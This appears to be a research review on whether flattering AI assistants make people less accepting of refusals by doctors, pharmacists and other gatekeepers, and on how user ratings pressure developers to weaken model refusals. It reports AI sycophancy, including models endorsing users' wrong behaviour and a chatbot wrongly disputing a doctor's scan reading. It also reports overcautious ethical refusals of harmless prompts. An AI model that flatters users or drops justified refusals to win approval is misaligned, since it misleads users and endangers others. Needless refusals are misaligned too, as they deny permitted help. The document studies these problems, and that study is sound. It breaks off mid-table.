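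Sycophancy did not have a larger effect on the primary outcomes among people with weaker social networks, so loneliness does not seem to drive its effects. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more. This makes it less likely that satisfaction fell because the chatbot had turned people against their friends.

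If the satisfaction result holds up, people give some weight (w > 0) to their experience with AI when they judge time spent with friends, but they may give it none when they judge an exchange at a pharmacy counter.

In the fifth experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance, and the rest chose one of the two that did not flatter them. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the choice reflects a first impression.

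### Agreement can also make people surer of themselves

Someone may resist a refusal because an assistant has convinced them that they are right, even if their standards for other people haven't changed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in personal disputes. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers, and the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. Given posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases where the community had judged it wrong.

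They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one side or the other.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, with the sycophantic reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
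|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying who supposedly wrote the reply | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received sycophantic replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

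The experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral reply, so part of these differences may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies for agreement.

These effects were the same whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI, even though they trusted the supposed person more. A friend who always takes your side could do the same damage, but AI agrees more often than people do and is always available.

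Suppose the man with the sinus infection spends Saturday morning with an assistant that agrees he needs antibiotics. He may argue with the pharmacist because he is sure she is wrong. On this account, he resists the refusal he has discussed with the assistant but could accept a different one the following week as calmly as ever. This goes beyond the evidence, since the experiments involved personal conflicts and not refusals by professionals.

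### Two weeks without an assistant

If assistants raise people's standards for each other, giving up AI should eventually lower those standards again. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages that broke the rules. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so they are more like ordinary users than people seeking companionship are.

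Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person (by 0.18). Their satisfaction with social interactions rose by 0.14 standard deviations, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.053). This outcome is the most relevant to whether AI raises the standard people hold each other to, and it moved in the predicted direction. Even a firmer result would not show that standards had changed, because seeing friends more often could also make people more satisfied.

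Written answers from people who gave up AI for two weeks fit the idea that an assistant is another source of help. In those answers, 7.7% said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for something they would otherwise have got from AI, such as recipes or help with brainstorming. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

The timing of the effects is harder to interpret. The difference in how many people participants dealt with each day grew over the two weeks, and loneliness was still lower two weeks after the ban ended. If AI only gave people an alternative to each other, the effects might have appeared at once and vanished when it came back. But seeing people takes time to arrange, and the two-week group also reported using AI less afterwards, so the timing doesn't rule this out. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but hours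 of daily use made no difference. That could mean the effects of AI build up over the years, or that early adopters differ from later ones.

The experiment also had practical weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and some may have expected to feel better. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes people who could not imagine coping without it. More of the two-week group finished the final survey (86%, against 74%), though Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout. About a fifth of the two-week participants who finished the survey had broken the ban.

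*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found no change in time spent with others, but it compared two kinds of chatbot, while this experiment compared having AI with not having it. The two results are compatible because any assistant may replace some requests to other people, and a flattering one may replace no more of them than a neutral one.

The longest study to follow users looked at AI companions rather than assistants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and then surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But users chose whether to have companions, and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey, so the study is weak evidence that companionship lowers well-being.

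Using an assistant could also affect tolerance by reducing contact with people, even without raising standards or forming a habit. Colleagues are sometimes busy and friends sometimes say no, so a person who asks an assistant instead gets less practice at being turned down. The experiments on rats suggest that such practice might help, but none of these studies tested it in people.

### Judging a stranger after working with an AI

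Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, tested whether people's attitudes towards a machine carry over to humans. In two experiments, participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption for a photograph with a partner. Half believed their partner was an AI, and half believed it was another participant called Alex. The partner was always GPT-4, with slightly different instructions so that Alex wrote more like a person. Everyone then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by a third person, Taylor.

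People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor a lower rating (d = 0.24). The same happened in the second experiment, whether participants believed Taylor would see the rating (d = 0.24) or not (d = 0.21). Better jokes did not explain the AI group's lower ratings, because 946 other people found the captions from the two groups equally funny. The researchers recruited 1,261 participants in total. Their main analysis of the second experiment used only the 526 people who had passed a comprehension check, but including everyone gave similar results.

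Both groups used the same model, so the effect came from what people believed about their partner, not from how accommodating it was. Believing they were talking to an AI made people more demanding. They also treated it more like a tool, asked it for more captions and wrote fewer themselves, but they were not significantly less polite.

These results are consistent with a habit but do not demonstrate one. A habit forms through repetition, and participants had a single conversation of under three minutes and gave their rating straight afterwards. People with more experience of AI did not show a larger effect, though they might have if years of giving orders to assistants had shaped how they judged others. Tey and colleagues say it is not yet known how long the effect lasts, and suggest that a short break before judging someone might remove it.

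It is also unclear which group changed, because the experiments had no group that worked alone. Working with Alex may have made people kinder to the next stranger, and working with the AI may have had no effect. This matters because an assistant does not always replace a colleague. Someone who used to write emails alone and now writes them with ChatGPT hasn't lost any human company, and nothing in these experiments suggests they would become harsher.

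### A partner that always cooperates

In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) varied both the label and the partner's behaviour, so they could separate the effects of the two. Their 4,171 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

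Participants first played ten rounds with a computer program they believed was either a bot or a person. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or copied the participant's previous move (tit for tat). Participants then played ten rounds with a real person. In two experiments, the researchers compared how often participants cooperated with that person.

| What differed in the first ten rounds | Odds of cooperating with the next person, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
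|---|---|---|
| Supposed bot, compared with supposed human | 0.48 times | 0.74 times |
| Partner that always cooperated, compared with one that chose at random | 1.86 times | 1.60 times |
| Tit-for-tat partner, compared with one that chose at random | 3.11 times | 1.93 times |

Believing that their first partner was a bot made people less cooperative with the next human, in line with the results on captions. But a first partner that always cooperated made people more cooperative with the next human, and the effect was about as large whether they thought that partner was a bot or a person. Participants treated the next person better after bots that always cooperated than after bots that chose at random, which is evidence against the claim that compliant machines spoil people.

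Multiplying the ratios gives an estimate of the combined effect of the label and the behaviour. Someone who had played with an always-cooperating bot would have about 0.89 times the odds of cooperating in the first experiment, and 1.18 times in the second, compared with someone who had played with a supposed human choosing at random. So the two effects nearly cancelled out. This estimate is rough because both effects could change from round to round.

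An always-cooperating bot is a crude model of an accommodating assistant. It never objects, but it also doesn't answer questions or follow orders, and participants lost something whenever they were generous to it. In the second experiment, the benefit of having had an always-cooperating partner faded by the third round with the new person. People also took advantage of cooperative bots more than of cooperative humans. The analysis of the later rounds adjusted for how often each participant had cooperated in the first ten rounds. If people learned to exploit others by practising on a bot, this adjustment would remove part of that effect, so the table may understate the role of habit.

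In the first experiment, people who had played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was not a real person either, which might have made them less cooperative. The second experiment paired people differently, which removed the overall difference in suspicion. The effect of the bot label was smaller but still clear.

Harrell and Traeger think the label works through empathy. Participants felt less concern for a bot even before playing with it, and this partly explained why they later cooperated less with a human.

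### Warm machines and unfair ones

Other research suggests that the danger comes from machines that seem too human. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) report five main studies of how people see others after encountering robots or virtual assistants. When a machine appeared able to understand and express emotion, people saw its mind as more human. They then saw actual people as less human and became more willing to accept poor treatment of employees.

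Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation. A machine with feelings seems to belong in the same category as people, but most of us still think it has less of a mind than a person. Grouping the two together therefore lowers our view of people. Machines with only cognitive abilities did not have this effect. The effect reversed when the machine had abilities that no human has, because people then contrasted it with humans.

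This bears more directly on gatekeepers than most of the other research, because it concerns how customers think staff should be treated. But the effect comes from the machine's apparent emotions and has little to do with its compliance. If Kim and McGill are right that people behave badly because they see the machine as almost human, a warmer assistant should make things worse, and a warm one that often refuses could do more harm than a cold one that does whatever users ask. This is hard to reconcile with Harrell and Traeger's explanation that people feel too little for a machine, which implies that a warmer assistant should help.

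Unfair treatment by an AI can also affect how people respond to others. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments with 2,425 people. Participants received an unfair share of money or tasks from either an AI or a person. In a second game, they could then give up some of their own reward to punish a different person who had acted selfishly. In every experiment, participants treated unfairly by an AI were less likely to punish that person than those treated unfairly by a human. The rates were 12% and 19%, respectively, in the first experiment, and 64% and 77% in the last, where the choices had real consequences. The difference was about ten percentage points both in an experiment from the year before ChatGPT's release and in one from the year after.

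The researchers attribute this to people blaming an AI less for being unfair, which leaves them with less desire to punish unfairness afterwards. They count the decline as a harm because they regard punishing a wrongdoer at one's own expense as a service to others. But it also means these people are more tolerant of bad behaviour from a human. No group in the experiments received a fair share from an AI, so the results show the effect of unfairness coming from a machine instead of a person, but not whether a generous machine would make people less forgiving.

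NTU Singapore's *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind?* (2026) describes a similar effect in shops, restaurants and hotels. Customers of AI-run services were less willing to donate or volunteer afterwards than customers served by people. The researchers attribute this to feeling less connected to others rather than to fear or distrust of AI. This study also compares machines with people, but testing the claim about accommodating assistants requires comparing machines that behave differently.

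### The norm leakage hypothesis

Gu, Chen and colleagues combine several of these results into a single theory in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. For decades, researchers have argued that people treat computers as they treat each other, for instance by being polite to them. Gu and colleagues propose that people now also carry communication habits they acquire with AI into how they talk to and judge humans, which they call norm leakage.

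The proposed process starts when a user gives an assistant short commands. The assistant responds quickly and agreeably however curt the user is, so the user learns that there is no need to be polite or explain. With repetition, this becomes a habit, and it is more likely to carry over to conversations with people the more the AI conversation resembles a human one. Sycophancy strengthens the process because an assistant that agrees and flatters never makes the user justify a request or apologise for a rude one.

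Gu and colleagues add that some users may come to expect others to be highly competent but have little will of their own. These users might then find it "anomalous or frustrating" when a person resists them or enforces a rule. This is close to the claim that accommodating assistants make people less tolerant of gatekeepers. It also links the two processes, since people who get used to giving commands come to expect others to obey. But this is a prediction, for which Gu and colleagues cite a review of research on politeness between humans and machines, and they describe it as an open question whether such expectations extend to human relationships.

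They also acknowledge that the rest of the theory is uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from brief experiments, and nobody knows whether the effects accumulate, last, or extend beyond laboratories and early adopters. People may not carry habits learned with AI into their dealings with each other, particularly in close relationships or when the stakes are high. A patient assistant might even teach people patience. Messaging apps also made people more curt long before chatbots arrived, so any effect of AI would be hard to isolate.

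Some of the evidence fits the theory poorly. Tey and colleagues found that people were about as polite to a supposed AI as to a supposed human, although the theory predicts a loss of politeness. Harrell and Traeger found that always-cooperating bots made people more cooperative, but if sycophancy multiplies the harm, the most accommodating machines should do the most damage. Gu and colleagues cite Harrell and Traeger's study for its defecting bots and do not discuss the cooperative ones.

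*Can chatbots teach us how to behave* is more sceptical, calling it unclear how people's behaviour towards AI assistants affects their real-life interactions. Insulting an assistant doesn't hurt it, so rudeness matters mainly if it carries over to people. Gu and colleagues suggest following users over time and linking how they talk to AI with how they talk to humans. That would show whether the same people are curt with both, but not whether AI made them curt, because they may always have been. Randomly assigning people to assistants, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would avoid this problem.

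If similarity matters as much as Gu and colleagues think, gatekeepers who work through text, such as online moderators and doctors who answer patients' messages, should be the first to notice a change. A patient may message a clinic and a chatbot on the same screen within an hour. Talking to a pharmacist across a counter is less like that, so habits from using a chatbot should carry over less easily.

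### None of these experiments included a human refusal

The experiments measured how people expected a conversation to go, how satisfied they were with their social lives, whether they would apologise, how they rated a joke and whether they cooperated in a game. None of them had participants ask a person for something and get refused, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people accept refusals.

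Judging someone more harshly doesn't necessarily make their refusal harder to accept. The man with the sinus infection could think the pharmacist is unfriendly and still go home without arguing, or think she is excellent and argue for ten minutes because he believes an exception would do no harm.

Harrell and Traeger's games come closest to testing tolerance for refusals, because a human partner who defects has in effect declined to cooperate. Their published analysis covers how often people cooperated overall and how soon they first defected, but it does not isolate how people reacted to a partner's first defection, which would be more informative about tolerance. If participants who had just played with an always-cooperating bot stopped cooperating with a human partner after one defection, while other participants kept cooperating, that would be some evidence of lower tolerance.

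With a few changes, Tey and colleagues' method could test how people respond to a refusal. Participants would work with a partner they believed to be an AI or a person, and the partner would either do everything they asked or sometimes object. Participants would then ask Taylor for help with a second caption, and Taylor would politely decline. The researchers would count how many people asked again, complained or offered something in return. If people pushed harder after working with an accommodating partner, whether they thought it was an AI or a person, that would suggest a raised standard. If they pushed harder after working with a supposed AI, whether or not it had objected, that would suggest habit.

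## Are doctors, teachers and other gatekeepers finding it harder to say no?

Doctors turn down requests every day, and researchers were measuring how patients react long before AI assistants existed. Their results show how much refusals bother patients and how that displeasure could push doctors towards unsafe care. The evidence that AI has changed any of this is newer and much more limited.

### What a refusal does to a doctor's ratings

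The most detailed study covers 1,319 visits by 1,141 adults to 56 family doctors at a Californian medical centre in 2015 and 2016. According to I.M. Matters' *Denial of some patient requests, but not others* (2017), patients made at least one request in 68% of the visits, and the doctors agreed to 85% of all requests. The researchers, led by Anthony Jerant, compared the satisfaction of patients who did and did not get what they asked for, adjusting for differences in health, personality and worry.

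| What the doctor refused | Difference in satisfaction (percentile points) |
|---|---|
| New medication other than painkillers or antibiotics | −20.4 |
| Referral | −19.8 |
| Pain medication | −10.7 |
| Laboratory test | −9.2 |
| Antibiotic, radiology test or other test | No clear difference |

A drop of 20 points would take a visit from the middle of the satisfaction ranking to the 30th percentile.

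The antibiotics result looks encouraging for the pharmacist, but it may rest on about 16 refusals, too few to rule out a drop of ten points. Patients asked for antibiotics in 8.1% of visits, or about 107, and the estimate of 16 assumes that doctors refused these requests as often as others. In a note published with the study, an editor attributes the result to campaigns against low-value care, which had prepared doctors to refuse antibiotics and scans.

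The study also relied on patients to report their own requests and refusals. Someone who disliked a visit for another reason may remember a suggestion to wait as a refusal. The same problem affects *Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round*, which links disagreement between doctor and patient to low satisfaction in hospital. Disagreement may damage the relationship, or a poor relationship may lead to more disagreement.

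Telemedicine ratings show a clearer pattern. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) analysed 47,695 rated video visits for bronchitis and upper respiratory infections such as colds, which they say never warrant antibiotics. Clinicians received five stars in 97.7% of visits that ended with an antibiotic, 95.6% of those that ended with another prescription, such as a nasal spray, and 92.4% of those with no prescription.

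The gap is much wider for one-star ratings, which followed 0.1% of visits with an antibiotic and 2.4% of visits with no prescription, a 17-fold difference. They followed 0.4% of visits with a non-antibiotic prescription, so patients may have minded getting no prescription at all more than not getting antibiotics. However, Kambam and colleagues did not record who had asked for antibiotics, and patients who got a prescription may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

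### How displeasure becomes a prescription

Bad ratings can lead to unsafe care only if doctors worry about them and prescribe differently to avoid them. American doctors have reason to worry, because patient ratings affect health system rankings, reimbursement and clinicians' financial incentives, as Kambam and colleagues note. They also note that clinicians in surveys have named fear of a poor rating as one reason for prescribing too many antibiotics. These surveys record what clinicians believe about their own motives. Comparing prescribing before and after an employer tied pay to ratings would provide stronger evidence.

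Refusing can also take more effort than agreeing. Joseph Ross, a physician at Yale, told The Rheumatologist that doctors are wary of denying requests partly because explaining why a patient doesn't need something takes longer than ordering it. The telemedicine visits that ended without a prescription were slightly shorter than those that ended with an antibiotic (8.4 minutes against 9.3), but many of the patients who left without a prescription may not have asked for one.

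An experiment with actors provides better evidence that patients can change what doctors prescribe. In a trial published in 2005, Richard Kravitz and colleagues had actors visit doctors and report symptoms of depression or of adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress for which antidepressants have little proven benefit. Among the actors portraying adjustment disorder, 55% of those who asked for an advertised drug by name received an antidepressant, compared with 10% of those who asked for nothing. The doctors may have wanted to avoid displeasing a patient, or they may have taken the request as a sign of how badly the patient felt.

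Some doctors refuse requests for drugs without saying so. In *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs*, one Chinese doctor described telling patients that a drug was out of stock, and another suggested that they try a drugstore. The doctors recognised that this could lead to poor care, because most drugstores have a commercial interest in selling. The doctor avoids prescribing an unnecessary drug, but the patient may still get it, and any refusal is left to the pharmacist.

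Clinicians in Malawi described a similar pressure, with no AI involved, in *Determinants of clinician and patient to prescription of antimicrobials*. Almost all said that patients who were refused antimicrobials thought the clinician incompetent, and some expected those patients to go elsewhere.

Clinicians can resist the pressure. The telemedicine clinicians were trained in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal, and they prescribed antibiotics for upper respiratory infections almost 75% less often than published telehealth rates would suggest. Patients still gave five stars to more than 95% of the visits they rated. Training had not removed the problem, though, because the clinicians gave antibiotics to 30% of patients with bronchitis.

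### Patients who bring a chatbot's answer

When a patient who uses AI disputes a doctor's decision, the assistant may have led the patient to expect more from human service. It may also have provided a second opinion, an alternative to the doctor, or information that helped the patient make a better request. The patient might also have argued without using AI. Most published accounts are too brief to distinguish between these explanations, though some fit one better than another.

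One night in July 2026, a drunk man with a head wound came to an emergency department in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. A scan showed no bleeding inside his skull. The doctor then heard the man's phone reading out an answer from Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot. Doubao had interpreted the scan report as showing a bleed and suggested that the doctor was mistaken. The report mentioned a "high-density shadow", which can indicate either bleeding or a harmless calcium deposit. According to Ifeng's *Doctor, Doubao Says Your Diagnosis Is Wrong* (2026), the doctor explained this, but the man was not persuaded and became agitated. She called in a neurosurgeon, who reviewed the scan again in front of him and agreed with her. The visit took half an hour, three times as long as usual.

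This looks like a second opinion that happened to be wrong. Anyone who is told they may have a brain bleed has good reason to press the doctor, however accommodating their assistant usually is.

For *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (2026), Kim, An and colleagues collected accounts from South Korean psychiatrists in late 2025. Some described patients who asked for drugs a chatbot had recommended or used it to check the psychiatrist's advice. One patient was angry and lost trust in the attending psychiatrist, whose diagnosis differed from ChatGPT's. The psychiatrist who reported this said the doctor's diagnosis was right, because the patient had told ChatGPT only about the symptoms they acknowledged. When an assistant has only the patient's account, its answers can make the patient more certain of being right, as can also happen when someone consults it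 about a quarrel with a friend.

Other patients in the same study made their psychiatrists' work easier. One regularly summarised their conversations with AI and asked for the psychiatrist's opinion, which the psychiatrist thought made good use of a short appointment. Kim and colleagues asked for memorable experiences, so their results show what can happen, but not how often it happens or whether it is becoming more common.

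*Why Do Doctors Sigh When Patients Bring AI Diagnoses?* (Lü, Lin and Chen, 2026) describes a family in China who insisted that a surgeon remove at least 30 lymph nodes during an operation for stomach cancer. The request was better informed than most, since research does link more thorough removal to better outcomes, but it was wrong as a fixed rule because the right number depends on the patient and the stage of the cancer. A doctor in Beijing told the same reporters that few of her patients brought AI results, and that most accepted her explanation that they needed tests first.

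Lü and colleagues also report a Fudan University survey in which about 70% of the doctors who answered had met patients who used AI to look up health information. When the AI's answer differed from their own, 48% discussed it further with the patient, 20% explained the difference in detail, and under 3% simply rejected it. The article gives no sample size, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as 75. The survey also has no earlier figures for comparison, so it can't show whether these conversations have become more common.

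Doctors faced the same dilemma when patients first brought in printouts from the web. *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, based on a survey of 1,050 American physicians in the early 2000s, describes doctors torn between refusing inappropriate requests based on what patients had found online and protecting their own satisfaction scores. Chatbots may therefore have changed where patients get their ideas more than how they react to a refusal. Unlike a web page, however, a chatbot can reply to the doctor's explanation while the patient is still in the room.

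### A hospital that gave patients a chatbot

A randomised experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan avoids the weaknesses of these anecdotes. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,666 visits in June and early July 2025. Half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors received a link to a medical chatbot, usually about a day before their appointment. Most patients lived in an area where few people had used AI, so the comparison group probably had little experience with it.

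The chatbot did not encourage people to demand drugs. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, while it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The visits changed in the same directions:

- The share that ended with any prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 87%.
- The share that ended with an antibiotic fell by 1.5 points, from about 13%.
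- The share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%.

Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effects on actual users were probably about six times as large. The man with the sinus infection might have been less likely to ask for antibiotics after talking to this chatbot. A quick, agreeable assistant can still make its user more cautious, so the effect on gatekeepers depends on what it advises as well as how readily it answers.

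The rise in testing is closer to what we would expect if doctors were finding it harder to say no. It occurred mainly among doctors who welcomed medical knowledge that patients had found elsewhere, and hardly at all among those who thought patients should strictly follow orders. The researchers think the first group was accommodating patients' requests, although they can't rule out that doctors ordered tests to protect themselves from complaints. AI may have led some doctors to give in to requests for unnecessary tests, or it may have helped patients ask for useful ones.

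The pressure did not affect patients without the chatbot, who received similar care whether or not their doctor was also seeing patients who had it. The difference between the two groups of doctors disappeared when the experiment ended. A month with few users is a weak test of lasting pressure, but there was no sign that these doctors' standards had slipped.

Patients offered the chatbot were also less deferential in a survey after the visit. About 84.5% said they would fully follow the doctor's advice, compared with 90% of the others, and they found communication slightly less smooth. Fewer said they were very satisfied (83.3%, against about 86%), though that difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have changed patients' expectations, including how much they expected the doctor to explain. That would mean patients had higher standards only for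 explanation.

The survey may be unreliable, partly because only 13% of patients answered it and those offered the chatbot were less likely to answer. If 17% of the respondents had used the chatbot and nobody else was affected, full compliance among users would have had to fall by about 32 percentage points to produce the overall gap. That drop is implausibly large for one short conversation, unless users were much more likely than others to answer the survey. Hospital records showed no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

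The doctors' manner might also explain the lower ratings. In an earlier Chinese study that the researchers cite, people posing as well-informed patients received fewer unnecessary antibiotics but less courteous treatment. Patients treated less courteously can be less satisfied even if their expectations haven't risen.

Even this experiment did not record how patients reacted when a doctor refused them something. No published study, in medicine or any other field, appears to have measured people's tolerance for a gatekeeper's refusal before and after they started using AI, so the fourth step of the chain has not been tested directly where it matters most.

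### Why patients may still accept a no

Many patients seem to use AI to understand their doctors rather than to overrule them. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked AI about their symptoms. Most said that using AI maintained or strengthened their trust in doctors, either because the AI agreed with the doctor or because it explained what the doctor had said too briefly. When the AI and the doctor differed on minor points, people usually asked questions or consulted another doctor.

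One patient was afraid of having a tooth pulled. An AI assistant had mentioned irrigation, so when the dentist recommended extraction, the patient asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. The assistant had made the patient less willing to accept the dentist's first recommendation, and the patient and dentist both seem to have been content with the result.

Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people who had both used AI for health advice and seen a health professional. People who gave the AI's explanations higher ratings also trusted doctors more, but this may be because people who rate one thing highly often rate everything else highly too. The survey had no comparison group of people who had not used AI. Doctors also won't always know when AI has influenced a request, since many of the interviewees hid their AI use for fear of seeming distrustful.

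Patients may trust their doctor over a chatbot when the two disagree. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, patients checked the chatbot's answers against their doctors' explanations and trusted the chatbot less when the two conflicted. Ear, nose and throat patients surveyed for *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* also trusted doctors' recommendations most and had little confidence in advice from AI alone. Patients like these may want a person to make the final decision, including when the answer is no.

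Understanding the reason for a refusal may help too. *Patient Expectations, Satisfaction and Perceptions of Specialization in Family Medicine*, a Turkish study, asked patients whether they would be pleased if their doctor did not refuse a request for antibiotics. Those who disagreed had higher health literacy. An assistant that explains why antibiotics don't work on viruses could make a refusal easier to accept, but this correlation can't show that teaching patients changes their reaction.

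Research on procedural justice gives a more general reason to expect people to tolerate refusals. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in a 1988 book that people's willingness to accept a decision depends heavily on how the decision-maker reached it. They care whether they had a chance to speak, and whether the person in charge was neutral and treated them with respect. In a later experiment by Lind and colleagues, students had to meet a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some not at all. Even the students who spoke only afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did.

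On this view, the man at the pharmacy could accept a refusal if the pharmacist listened to him and applied the same rule to everyone. His assistant might still make that harder, because he can talk to it about his sinuses for as long as he likes, whereas the average consultation at the Sichuan hospital lasted about nine minutes. Someone used to so much attention might come to feel that a busy professional hadn't listened, even if he never expected to get his way. None of the procedural justice studies described here tested this.

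### Teachers, officials and service staff

Outside medicine, evidence that AI has changed how people react to a refusal is hard to find. Stories about students demanding extensions or higher marks from teachers, or customers demanding refunds from shop staff, can't show a change without counts from before and after AI became common. The trade press claim that one-click shopping makes people intolerant of bank forms also lacks a before-and-after comparison.

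Schools offer an older parallel to the problem with doctors' ratings. A 2010 study by the economists Scott Carrell and James West looked at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Professors whose students did well in an introductory course tended to receive better evaluations, but their students tended to do worse in later courses that built on it. A college that rewards good evaluations could therefore discourage demanding teaching. AI would add to this pressure only if it made students harder to please.

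Courts may be seeing another change. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, who report that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in American federal civil cases. Many of these people may have had a grievance all along but no affordable way to pursue it, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they have become less tolerant of the decisions they are fighting.

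The same could happen with a disputed grade, a rejected insurance claim or a pharmacist's refusal. Writing a convincing complaint used to take an evening, and an assistant can draft one in a minute. If people complain whenever their annoyance outweighs the effort, they will complain more as the effort falls, even if they are no more annoyed than before. A school or benefits office that counted its appeals would see a rise either way, and its staff would have to answer every appeal.

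## Do users' reactions push developers to weaken refusals?

Users' annoyance at refusals can influence a model in three ways: developers train models on users' ratings and choices, public rankings affect which model businesses buy, and users can switch to a product that refuses less. Unlike a doctor who worries about ratings and changes one prescription at a time, an AI developer collects ratings from millions of people and can change how its assistant treats all of them at once.

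A developer that trains on users' ratings has a reason to refuse less even if users are as tolerant of refusals now as they were in 2023. Evidence of pressure on developers can therefore support the fifth step of the chain without supporting the third. The pressure does no harm when it removes refusals that protected nobody, so it matters whether the refusals that users objected to were mistakes.

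### How a rating changes a model

OpenAI (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, described how it updates ChatGPT. Slightly simplified, the process has four steps.

1. OpenAI takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers, written by people or by other models.
2. The model writes answers to a prompt.
3. Reward signals score each answer. They measure, for example, whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
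4. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

One common reward signal is a score from a second model, trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If people choose a full answer over a refusal nine times out of ten, the refusal's score ends up about 2.2 lower (the natural logarithm of 9), whether or not the refusal was justified.

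Suppose the man with the sinus infection asks for a website that sells antibiotics without a prescription. One response names a site, and the other declines and explains why. If people like him do the rating, they will rate the first response higher, and training will make the model more likely to name a site next time. Training on such ratings also discourages the model from admitting ignorance, since Nahar and colleagues found that people preferred even false answers to refusals.

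Developers can counter this by scoring safety separately or by asking raters a different question. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, which taught an earlier model to be evasive. Training on human preferences can therefore produce too many refusals as well as too few.

### How refusals fare against answers

The best evidence on how people vote comes from Chatbot Arena's comparisons between pairs of models. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier, which was 88% accurate on a test set, separated ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical ones, which cite the model's limits.

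Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ordinary answers 36%, with the rest lost or tied. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time. After adjusting for the models involved and the length and relevance of the responses, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

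Many of these refusals seem to have been mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels harmful text, did not flag 70% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters also judged refusals somewhat less harshly when the prompt was flagged. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts, 11% on flagged ones and 15% on those flagged for illegal activity. Refusals of prompts flagged for illegal activity lost 34% of the time, about as often as ordinary answers did overall, but half of the votes on them were ties, perhaps because the other model often refused too.

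Pasch did not compare earlier votes with later ones, so the votes show that people dislike refusals but not that they had become less tolerant of them. Chatbot Arena also makes refusals look worse than they do in ordinary use, because a voter usually sees a refusal beside another model's answer, while someone using a single assistant has to find an alternative.

Developers increasingly replace human judges with AI models, which rate refusals more favorably than people do. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same comparisons.

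| Response | Wins, judged by people | Wins, judged by GPT-4o | Wins, judged by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
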